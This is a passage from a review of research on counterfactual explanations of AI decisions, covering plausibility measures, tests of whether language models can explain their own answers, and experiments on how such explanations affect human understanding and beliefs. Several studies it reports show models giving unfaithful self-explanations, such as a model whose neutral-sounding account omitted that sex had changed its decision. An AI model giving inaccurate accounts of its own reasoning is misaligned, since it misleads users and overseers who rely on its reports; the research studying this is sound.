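*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the average distance from the altered case to the training cases in the desired class. This is easy to compute but can overrate implausible cases. Suppose half of a bank's approved applicants have a debt of £2,000 and the other half £20,000. An altered case with a debt of £11,000 is £9,000 away from them on average, and so is one with a debt of £2,000. The two cases therefore count as equally plausible, although no approved applicant has a debt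 near £11,000.

Plausibility can also conflict with durability. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the method with the most plausible altered cases, PPCEF, scored only 37% for surviving retraining on one dataset. On another, PPCEF scored 73% and a method called CROCE scored 100%, but CROCE's changes were about twice as large and its altered cases were about three times as far from real ones.

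Developers can also change the system instead of the explanation. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their counterfactuals are more plausible. The method reduced implausibility by almost 60% on one dataset and by about 10% on three real-world ones, but had no significant effect on two others.

### Asking a language model to explain itself

Users can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what would have changed its answer, but this does not replace these methods. The model produces its reply in the same way as any other text, without necessarily testing the altered case first, so the explanation may not even be valid.

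Researchers use three steps to test whether a model correctly explains its own decisions. First, they give the model details about a person, such as age and education, and ask whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Next, they ask the model for the smallest edit to those details that would change its answer. Finally, they give the edited details to the same model in a fresh conversation. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was wrong.

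The revised input has to be tested in a fresh conversation because the model may otherwise repeat the target answer from earlier in the conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, compared fresh and continued conversations for seven models on six datasets, without asking for the smallest edit. For school maths problems, they asked each model to revise the problem so that the model's answer would be a particular number. The models then gave that number 0% to 13% of the time in a fresh conversation, and 17% to 86% of the time with the earlier conversation still visible.

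In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets and brownies weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed a weight of 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem afresh, it answered 26. The model's arithmetic was at fault at least as much as its self-knowledge, so the maths results are weak evidence about how well models can predict their own answers. Six of the seven models succeeded at least 84% of the time when they had to revise sentences from film reviews to turn praise into criticism or the reverse.

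Validity alone is too easy a test, because a large enough edit will change almost any answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured minimality, meaning how close an edit comes to the smallest one that works. This is normally very hard to measure for a language model, because the number of possible texts is unlimited. They therefore used small artificial datasets that contained every possible case, such as an income dataset of 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. They asked each model about every case, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

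They measured the size of an edit by dividing the change in each input by that input's full range, then averaging over the inputs. For example, adding eight years to a person's age is a change of 8/79 in age and none in education, or about 0.05 overall. The excess distance is how much larger an edit is than the smallest one that works. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3, with the excess distance averaged over valid edits only.

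| Dataset | Any edit: valid | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

When asked for any edit that would change its answer, o3 always produced one that did, but its edits were much larger than necessary. An excess of 0.16 on the income data is equivalent to changing a person's age by about 25 years more than needed. To get a house price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This counterfactual is valid, but a user learns almost nothing from it about why the original house fell short.

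When Mayne and colleagues asked seven models for the smallest edit, o3 usually changed too little, and the other six behaved similarly. With this request, average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, and across all three datasets the models found the exact smallest edit only about 15% of the time.

Random variation between runs doesn't seem to be the main problem here. Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is poor evidence about whether a model's explanation is faithful. But when Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed explanations failed with every wording. Difficulty measuring distance doesn't explain the best models' failures either, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials.

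A more likely reason is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues examined 30 chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B. Many referred to the decision boundary of some outside model, and none addressed whether the edit would change DeepSeek's own answer. Detailed instructions to predict its own answers raised the validity of its edits only from 21% to 23%.

The newest model in that study was o3, from April 2025, so current models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three steps more recently, but on ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Model size made a large difference. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer 4% of the time and the largest 89% of the time, averaged over three ways of asking. In Dehghanighobadi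 and colleagues' main results, the larger of their two Llama models also did better on all six datasets, although they had written that smaller models tended to do better.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, so 89% looks like a big improvement on 36%, though it is easy to change more text than necessary without noticing. In their illustration, the original review calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the edited review replaces all three complaints with praise, when changing one or two might have been enough. They measured how much of the original text survived, and they state that this doesn't show that an edit was the smallest possible.

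The researchers also asked each model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits were then usually closer to the words human annotators had marked as important, but they didn't reliably change the answer more often. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to people without describing the model more accurately.

### Predicting the system from its explanation

Users often want to know how a system will treat cases other than the one in the explanation. Counterfactual simulatability is whether someone can infer from the explanation what the system does on related inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its explanation has misled the reader,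 even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses two scores to measure how well an explanation helps readers guess what a model will do in other cases. Precision is the share of those guesses that match what the model does. Generality is the variety of cases readers can guess about. The explanation "all aquatic animals swim" lets readers guess about many cases but may mislead them on several, while "dolphins have tails built for swimming" covers few cases with less risk of error. Chen and colleagues found that precision didn't correlate with how plausible an explanation seemed, so training a model to please its users may not make its explanations more informative.

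The reader can be a person or another language model. Using a model makes it practical to test thousands of cases, but it has the same drawback as the program that stood in for users in Mothilal and colleagues' test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), five language models predicted the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and some models were in both groups. The cases came from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each predictor saw a case, the model's answer, and a second real case that differed from the first in at most two features. It then predicted the model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

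This comparison is important because many answers are easy to guess anyway. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Random variation in the answers accounts for some, but not most, of the shortfall from 100%. For one model, Mayne and colleagues calculated that perfect prediction would have scored 78%, while its explanations scored 36%.

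The explanations therefore contained real information about the models' behaviour. But after reading about 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car hit four men or swerve into four women. It let the car go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Its explanation sounded neutral but did not mention sex, which had changed the decision.

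This case was not typical. In the income predictions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied real chatbot conversations instead of tables. Their program looks for odd behaviour, edits the user's message, and samples 30 new responses to see whether the behaviour changes. For instance, in 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". When the program renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the error, so the names had caused most of the errors.

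The researchers then asked other language models to predict which edits would matter. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity gave the predictors no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Training a model on the results of such edits made it better at predicting its own behaviour, but it still did no better than a strong outside model. When the researchers trained models to write free-form explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

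Researchers disagree about whether a model can explain itself better than other models can. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' explanations of their own answers scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models have an advantage in predicting the effects of changes to their own internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models on the same data about one of them. These tests measure different abilities, so the results may all be correct. For users, an advantage of 2 to 4 points matters less than the large share of a model's behaviour that they still can't predict from its explanations.

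### When a partial explanation is enough

Mayne and colleagues argue that imperfect explanations from language models are worth having because they help on average. They add that helping on average isn't enough where safety depends on the worst case. Kalyvas and colleagues regard a model's counterfactuals as useful evidence of what it relies on, provided nobody mistakes them for direct access to its reasoning.

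A caveat can help when the problem is that an explanation is incomplete. A bank's letter can say that other changes would also have led to approval, and it can give the date after which the advice may no longer hold. If a language model suggests a larger edit than necessary, the edit can still be useful if it comes with a warning that a smaller one might have been enough. The user at least learns what kind of change works, though she can't tell how much of it she needs.

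The reply is much weaker when the explanation is false. If the edit it describes doesn't change the answer, a warning that explanations are sometimes wrong doesn't help the user recognise that this one is. An applicant also can't act on an altered case that could never occur, although a developer might learn from it that the system behaves strangely in such cases. A general statement that other factors may have mattered wouldn't have revealed the role of sex in GPT-5.2's choice.

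In these cases it is better to run the altered input than to ask for an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that investigating one behaviour completely with their program costs $1 to $2. But running altered inputs requires access to the system, which a loan applicant usually doesn't have, so the bank or an outside auditor would have to do it for her.

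## Experiments on whether people understand the system better

People can learn nothing about a system from an explanation that describes it correctly. Researchers usually test whether people learn from explanations with a two-phase experiment. In the training phase, participants see a series of cases with the system's results and, depending on their group, one kind of explanation or none. In the test phase, they predict the system's results on new cases. Everyone sees the results during training, so any difference between the groups' test scores comes from the explanations.

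Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used this design with 127 volunteers. They invented an app called SafeLimit, which judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applied a common approximate formula to five facts about a person: units of alcohol drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the stomach was full. For each of 40 training cases, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw it. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another group read matched causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. In the test phase, participants predicted the app's answers for new people, without explanations or feedback.

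Participants can't raise their scores in such a test by liking the explanation or wanting to please the researchers. But a high score doesn't mean someone would make good decisions. A person who predicted SafeLimit perfectly would repeat every error of its approximate formula. A participant could also do fairly well without learning anything about the app, just by knowing that heavy drinkers tend to be over the limit. Some researchers therefore use meaningless data so that prior knowledge can't help, but this makes the task less realistic.

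### Counterfactuals compared with plain causes

According to figures cited in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the counterfactual group predicted 63.6% of SafeLimit's answers correctly in the test phase, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals improved predictions compared with no explanation, but not compared with causal explanations. The improvement over no explanation was small, since 4.6 percentage points would be about two more correct answers in a test of 40 cases. The experiment doesn't prove that the two kinds of explanation are equally good, because three groups of about 40 people are probably too few to detect a difference of 2 points.

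Still, Warren and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to do better than causal explanations, because they make people think about two possibilities instead of one. Counterfactuals also contain more information. Both explanations attribute John's result to his drinking, but only the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have kept him under the limit. This extra fact may not have helped because it applies only to people like John. A lighter woman who drank 3 units might be over the limit.

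Participants also understood explanations about categories, such as sex or a full stomach, more readily than explanations about quantities, such as weight or units. If Mary would have been under the limit at 80 kg instead of 75 kg, the reader still has to guess at which weight between the two the answer changes. The categories "empty stomach" and "full stomach" have no values between them. The figures in a loan letter are mostly quantities. Warren and colleagues suggest that an applicant may understand a change in her credit score "from bad to good" better than one from 3.4 to 4.6.

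Byrne finds the same pattern in a review that includes later work. People predict a system's decisions better with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but causal explanations help just as much. Yet people tend to rate counterfactuals as more helpful. Some of this evidence comes from Byrne's own group, including the SafeLimit experiment, but she cites other researchers who also found no significant advantage for counterfactuals.

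### When the explanation gives the answer away

An experiment on chest X-rays found much larger benefits, but its design makes them hard to interpret. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to alter an X-ray so that a classifier would change its answer from pneumonia to healthy or the reverse. This succeeded for about 95% of images. They asked 118 people, nearly all without experience in healthcare, to predict the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. One group could move a slider to turn the X-ray gradually into its counterfactual. For two other groups, the slider revealed highlights over the areas that had most influenced the classifier's answer, according to LIME for one group and LRP, another feature attribution method, for the other.

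The counterfactual group predicted better than the other two groups by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect. However, participants saw the explanation for the same X-ray whose result they had to predict. Since a counterfactual shows the opposite result, lungs that grew clearer as the slider moved were lungs that the classifier had labelled "pneumonia". A participant who noticed this could answer correctly without knowing how cloudy a lung has to be for the classifier to call it pneumonia. The highlights didn't reveal the result, because they marked much the same areas either way. SafeLimit's explanations would have revealed the answer too, since only a person who is over the limit "would have been under" it, but the participants in that experiment didn't see them during the test.

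Mertes and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the classifier paid attention to. The right answer was cloudiness, and the counterfactual group's answers were closer to it than the LRP group's by 0.85 standard deviations and the LIME group's by 0.66. This is better evidence of learning, because nobody could read the answer off a particular image. It still doesn't show how much the counterfactuals helped, because every group saw explanations. The LRP and LIME highlights may have confused people who would have done better with the X-rays alone.

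### Better, worse and closest alternatives

Counterfactuals can describe a better result or a worse one. A bank can tell a refused applicant what would have got her the loan, or an approved applicant what would have lost it. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced the Alien Zoo, an online game that researchers have used to compare these two directions, among other things. Players feed a pack of aliens a mixture of five plants, and a model determines how much the pack grows or shrinks. At intervals, the game shows them a different mixture that would have changed the result.

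Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, had 161 people play 12 rounds of a game in which they chose mixtures of plant leaves to make a pack grow. The pack grew faster the more leaves of one plant the players chose, up to five, but only if they also chose one or two leaves of another. Players were not told this rule. After every second round, one group saw a mixture that would have been better, another saw one that would have been worse, and a third saw one of each. A control group saw only its own past choices. Players who saw better mixtures performed best.

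They may have succeeded partly by copying, since a player who sees a better mixture can simply choose it in the next round. But a survey after the game found that they also knew more about which plants mattered than players who saw worse mixtures. Kuhl and colleagues think this is because the explanation suited the players' goal of making the pack grow. If so, a worse alternative might teach more when the goal is to avoid harm. An experiment by Celar and Byrne on drink-driving and chemical safety gives slight support for this, since people's own decisions agreed more with the system's after comparisons with something worse.

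In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), players of the game learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from those that the program had restricted to plausible cases. The restriction usually makes the change larger, and a larger change is probably harder for players to compare with their own choice. This result may not apply to loan applicants, however. The players knew nothing about what aliens eat, so they couldn't tell a plausible mixture from an implausible one, whereas a loan applicant can tell that a 22-year-old is unlikely to have 20 years of work experience.

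### A range instead of a single point

The counterfactuals in these experiments each describe a single altered case, or point. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input, and any combination of values within those ranges changes the result. The invented bank from earlier scores applicants as 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt and approves anyone who scores at least 1. It could give the applicant a point counterfactual by telling her that it would have approved her with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. For an interval counterfactual, it could tell her that it would have approved her with any income from 40 to 45 and any debt from 8 to 10. Even the worst combination in these ranges, an income of 40 and a debt of 10, scores exactly 1.

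She should learn more from the range, because it covers many possible applicants at once and shows that she needn't hit an exact figure. But its upper end might make her think that an income of 50 is too high, although the bank would approve that too.

Röber and colleagues compared point and interval counterfactuals in an online experiment with 236 people, nearly all of whom had a university degree. Participants estimated house prices with an AI system's help. The houses were artificial and came from a public dataset based on real data from the Dutch market. The system, a collection of decision trees, accounted for 77% of the variation in the prices of houses it was not trained on. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would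 have lowered the system's estimate by 50,000. Each interval covered a tenth of an input's full range.

Every participant did three tasks, in the same order. The table compares the two counterfactual groups with the group that had no explanation.

| Task | What participants saw when they answered | Point counterfactuals | Interval counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price of 20 houses | The house, the AI's estimate and the explanation | No significant difference (−0.123, p = 0.079) | Smaller errors (−0.164, p < 0.05) |
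| Estimate the true price and predict the AI's estimate for 20 more houses | The house only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choose whether the AI or oneself should estimate the price of 30 houses | The house only, with 3 of 10 details hidden half the time | No significant difference | Chose the AI more often when all details were visible (3.989, p < 0.01) |

The feature importance group did not differ significantly from the control group in any task. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals improve both understanding and demonstrated trust more than the other explanations do. Demonstrated trust is trust that people show by relying on the system, rather than trust they report on a questionnaire.

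The evidence for better understanding is weaker than this suggests. Ranges reduced the size of people's errors by about a sixth of a standard deviation (−0.164), after the researchers transformed the errors to suit their statistical model. The effect of points was three quarters as large and just missed significance. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so their results show that ranges work better than no explanation at this task, but not that they work better than points.

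The first task also doesn't measure objective understanding in the usual sense, because participants estimated the true price while they could see the AI's estimate. Their own estimates were usually less accurate than the AI's, so they could have improved just by staying closer to its figure. If the ranges made that figure look more trustworthy, people would have made smaller errors without understanding the system any better. The second task is the standard test, and the ranges made no significant difference there. A range could plausibly teach people about more cases, but if it did, they should have done better on this second task.

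The effect on trust has a coefficient of 3.989, which multiplies the odds that a given participant chooses the AI by about 54, so someone who would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it 98% of the time. The difference between the groups' averages may be much smaller, because coefficients this large often arise when many participants make the same choice nearly every time. The effect disappeared when three details of the house were hidden, since people in all the groups then mostly chose the AI. Relying on the AI was usually sensible in this experiment, and Röber and colleagues didn't vary its accuracy, so they can't tell whether the intervals would also have led people to trust a bad system.

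### Letting users steer the search

Another proposal is to let users choose which counterfactuals they see. In earlier comparisons, people with interactive explanations often had access to more information than people with fixed ones, so any benefit could have come from the information instead of the control. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, separated the two. In their laboratory, 64 students of technical subjects spent half an hour exploring a system with five inputs, named only A to E, three of which affected the result. A version of DiCE generated the counterfactuals. The students could pick any of ten cases and ask for as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked.

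The groups differed only in who controlled the search. One group always got counterfactuals generated with the same settings. For the second group, the program chose at random which inputs to favour or leave out. In the third group, students made these choices themselves with sliders.

The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, counting both the cases they picked and the counterfactuals they requested. They also reported more mental effort and frustration, but they did not understand the system better. Kölmel and colleagues tested whether students could identify the inputs that mattered, predict results for new cases and choose changes that would reverse a result. The average score out of ten was 7.7 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random ones and 7.4 with sliders.

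With about 21 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and extra exploration may reveal little about a system with only five inputs. The students also used the sliders to leave out about a third of the inputs, twice as many as the random program did, which suggests another reason. Kölmel and colleagues think the students were making the task more manageable, and that operating the controls took effort they could have spent working out how the system behaved. The researchers recommend sensible default settings and suggestions about what each control could help the user find out.

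### How correct the explanation has to be

All these experiments treat the explanation as correct, or nearly so. Engineers try hard to make explanations more accurate, and they usually assume that users will understand more as a result. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the part of a curve on which a decision depended, so they resembled feature attributions and were not counterfactuals.

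Each curve rose and fell at random, but one stretch contained an added peak or valley. A simulated AI labelled the curve "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. The random ups and downs were about as large as the added peak or valley, so participants needed the heatmap to find the right stretch. In the fully correct condition, the heatmap marked exactly that stretch, apart from some noise. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch. After 20 training curves with feedback, participants predicted the labels of 20 more. They could see the heatmap during the test, but unlike the X-ray counterfactuals, it didn't reveal the answer, because it marked peaks and valleys the same way.

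| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants would have scored 50% by guessing, so they learned little from heatmaps that were 70% correct, and less correct heatmaps were hardly any worse. The difference in scores between heatmaps that were 100% and 85% correct could be anywhere from zero to 15 points. Improving a heatmap from 55% to 70% correct may therefore not help its users, even though it raises the computed score.

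Individual scores varied widely around these averages. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many of the others did no better than chance. In the two least correct conditions, nobody scored above 75%. The main effect of less correct heatmaps was that fewer people worked out how to use them, and more than half of the participants didn't manage this even with fully correct ones. Some seem to have looked only at the colours, since 23 people across the four groups described the heatmap and never mentioned the curve.

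People who predicted well could not always state the rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a different one, and 2 reported no pattern. The shape of a curve is hard to put into words, so some of them may have understood more than they could express. Others may have learned a trick that worked, without knowing what the AI was doing.

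Baer and colleagues point out that correctness takes a different form in counterfactuals, so researchers would have to vary it differently. A heatmap can be 85% in the right place, but a single proposed change either flips the result or doesn't. A set of counterfactuals could still include some that work and some that fail, but nobody knows how many can fail before a reader stops learning from the rest.

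### Feeling that one understands

People's own reports of how well they understand a system are a poor guide to how well they score when tested. In the SafeLimit experiment, counterfactuals earned higher ratings for satisfaction and trust than causal explanations did, but they didn't lead to better predictions. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who read contrastive rules had a stronger sense of understanding the app than people who got no explanations, but they were no better at predicting its advice.

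In Kölmel and colleagues' study, students with fixed settings rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 7 and those with sliders rated theirs at 3.1, but the two groups did about equally well in the test. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the students with fixed settings had an illusion of explanatory depth, the common tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complicated mechanism. The students with sliders had seen more of what the system could do, which perhaps made them more aware of what they didn't know.

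In the heatmap experiment, 37% of the people whose heatmaps were 55% correct agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were hardly better than guesses. With fully correct heatmaps, people who rated their understanding higher tended to predict somewhat better (the correlations for the five questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43). When the heatmaps were 85% correct, this connection nearly vanished, even though some people in that group still predicted well. Users usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't know whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

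Counterfactuals may be especially good at producing a feeling of understanding because they are short and clear. People asked on a questionnaire whether an explanation was helpful may be judging how well they understood the sentence rather than how well they understand the app. This is a guess, but it would explain why people rate counterfactuals above causal explanations.

The ratings have some value, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, however informative it is. But a company that chose between explanations by surveying its users would probably choose counterfactuals over causal statements, and could easily mistake the higher ratings for better understanding. Warren and colleagues worry that users could become more confident in an app's advice without learning anything about the app or its subject.

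### AI models in place of participants

Few methods for generating counterfactuals have been tested on people, partly because such experiments are slow and expensive. Kenny and colleagues adapted five published experiments to use AI models in place of people, and ran them on 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They didn't expect the models to reproduce people's scores, and tested only whether the models would put the explanations in the same order as people did, from most to least helpful.

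One of the five was the SafeLimit experiment. Language models were probably trained on text about the formula behind it, so Kenny and colleagues used an artificial rule instead and gave the inputs meaningless names. Each model received training examples with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or none, and then answered 300 test questions in each condition. Eight of the 14 models produced the same order as people, with counterfactuals first, causal explanations second and no explanation last. Another five partly matched that order, and one mostly reversed it.

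This is better than chance. Three conditions can come in six orders, so random answers would produce the human order about twice in 14 attempts. The 14 models aren't independent, however, since several come from the same companies and they have probably learned from much of the same text. Models that put counterfactuals first may also have matched a chance result in one sample, because Warren and colleagues did not find that counterfactuals led to better predictions than causal explanations. A new group of participants might well do best with causal explanations.

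The models also don't forget examples as people do, a drawback they share with the program that stood in for users in Mothilal and colleagues' test. SafeLimit's participants had to remember what they had learned from 40 cases, while a model has access to all its examples and their explanations when it answers.

Agreement between the models and people varied across the other experiments. The models matched people best when rating how likely they would be to watch a recommended film. They did worse on an experiment in which healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model, where two of the Claude models mostly reversed the human order. Kenny and colleagues say the models' rankings are most reliable when the explanations are of clearly different kinds and people's results differ by a lot. But a small experiment with people would also detect a large difference. The open questions,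 such as whether people learn more from a range than from a point, are about small differences between similar explanations, where the models are least reliable. Kenny and colleagues suggest using the models to decide which explanations are worth testing on people, not to replace participants.

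## Experiments on false beliefs and undue persuasion

An explanation can describe a system correctly and still leave people with a false belief about the world. Suppose a system predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned an office plant. People might then believe that buying a plant would get Tom a raise, but it would change only the prediction. The system relies on plants and high salaries going together in its data, which may happen because well-paid people are more likely to have their own offices.

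Somebody who tells Tom to buy a plant may understand the system perfectly but be wrong about what affects salaries. The applicant in Byrne's loan example instead misunderstands the bank's decision, because she assumes that the easiest thing to change was the main reason the bank refused her.

The mistake does more harm when the system only predicts an outcome than when it decides one. A bank's model decides who gets a loan, so if an applicant changes her data and flips the result, she gets the money. But nobody sets Tom's pay from the prediction, and medical predictions don't usually decide the outcome either. A system might predict that a patient would recover if his data showed him taking fewer drugs, simply because sicker patients take more of them. A doctor who then stopped his drugs could harm him.

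### Tom's office plant

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people make this inference. In the first of two experiments, 93 people in the UK and Ireland imagined that their friend Tom wanted to earn more. They considered nine features. Some could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree, and some seemed irrelevant, such as a smart watch or an office plant. Others were more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one, such as expensive clothes or a rented penthouse.

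Participants gave each feature two main ratings from 0 to 100, one for whether they would expect people with that feature to earn more and one for whether they would recommend that Tom get it to try to raise his salary. Someone thinking clearly about penthouses should give a high first rating and a low second one. Some questions told participants to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that they wouldn't reject a good idea for lack of either.

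A control group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system used the nine features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group of 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for every feature, including the one about the plant.

The table gives the p-values for the differences between groups in both experiments. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below .05. Every significant difference in the table was an increase.

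| Rating | Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people with this feature earn more? | Prediction against control | .03 | .001 |
| | Prediction plus counterfactual against prediction alone | .36 | .31 |
| Should Tom get it to earn more? | Prediction against control | .74 | below .001 |
| | Prediction plus counterfactual against prediction alone | below .001 | .02 |

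In Experiment 1, people who knew about the prediction thought the features were better signs of a high salary, but they were no more willing to recommend them to Tom. Counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend the features without further changing how strongly they thought the features indicated a high salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's beliefs about causes. If people had merely come to think that the features predicted salary better, they should also have rated them as better signs of a high salary.

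The increase appeared for most features, but not for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which even the control group had rated highly. The overall effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and Tešić and Hahn considered the sample too small.

They therefore repeated the experiment with a larger group of 271 people, about half of whom also saw a warning. Among those who saw no warning, counterfactuals again made people more willing to recommend the features. But this time the prediction alone did so too, whereas in the first experiment only the explanation had affected people's advice. (The main text gives p = .02 for the prediction's effect, but the appendix of Tešić and Hahn lists that value for the comparison between the counterfactual and prediction groups.) Counterfactuals seem to strengthen a mistake that people may already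 make when they hear what a system uses and predicts.

It is less clear that the counterfactual form was responsible. The experimenters told the prediction group that they didn't know how important each factor was to the system, while the explanation group learned that changing any one factor would have changed its prediction. A plain statement that the plant counted heavily might have made people just as willing to recommend one. The story may also have encouraged everyone who read about the system to use it for advice, since it described them finding the system while looking for ways to help Tom. The experiments are good evidence that counterfactuals can mislead people about causes, but no group received another type of explanation, so they can't show that counterfactuals mislead people more than other types do.

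Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for subjects people know less about than salaries. They also suspect that explanations that change several features at once would mislead people less, because people find simple explanations more convincing. Many of the methods described earlier try to change as few inputs as possible. If Tešić and Hahn are right, the resulting explanations would be easier to understand but also more likely to give readers a false idea of what causes what.

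### A warning about correlation

The warning in Experiment 2 stated that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one. For people who read counterfactuals, it added that the explanations described these correlations, not the actual causes of salary. The warning appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before giving their ratings.

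People who read counterfactuals with the warning were less willing to recommend the features than people who read them without it (p = .01). The warned group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = .63). The warning therefore seems to have removed most or all of the counterfactuals' effect, although a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 45 people.

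But their ratings were still higher than those of people who had never heard of the system, whether or not those people had read a general warning about correlation (p = .002 or less). The warning made no significant difference to people who saw only the prediction (p = .39). The system thus still had some influence on people's advice after they were told explicitly that it didn't identify causes.

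A good warning would make people less willing to recommend the plant without changing their opinion of the degree. The warning in this experiment appears to have lowered the ratings for almost every feature, though Tešić and Hahn describe this as a visible trend and did not test it separately. If the warning made people more sceptical of everything, Tom would avoid some bad advice but might also miss some good advice.

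It also had an unusually attentive audience. People often skim explanations, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues discovered by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Their online participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then decided again. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

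This figure probably exaggerates how little people read. The AI agreed with every participant's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to study the explanation. Spillner and colleagues also admit that they hid the instruction too well. Participants generally spent longer on their second decision when the AI disagreed with them. A refused loan applicant has a strong reason to read her letter, but a clerk who sees a hundred explanations a day and agrees with most of them could easily stop noticing an identical warning on each one.

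### False reasons for biased advice

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, studied the effects of false counterfactuals, whereas Tešić and Hahn's were true of their imaginary system. The 294 participants played hiring managers and made 60 choices, each between two candidates. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with recommendations from an "AI assistant", and the last 20 alone again.

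The assistant was really a simple rule. In every set of 20 pairs, 14 consisted of a man and a woman, and for these the assistant always recommended the woman to about half of the participants and the man to the others. About half of each group also read a counterfactual explanation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

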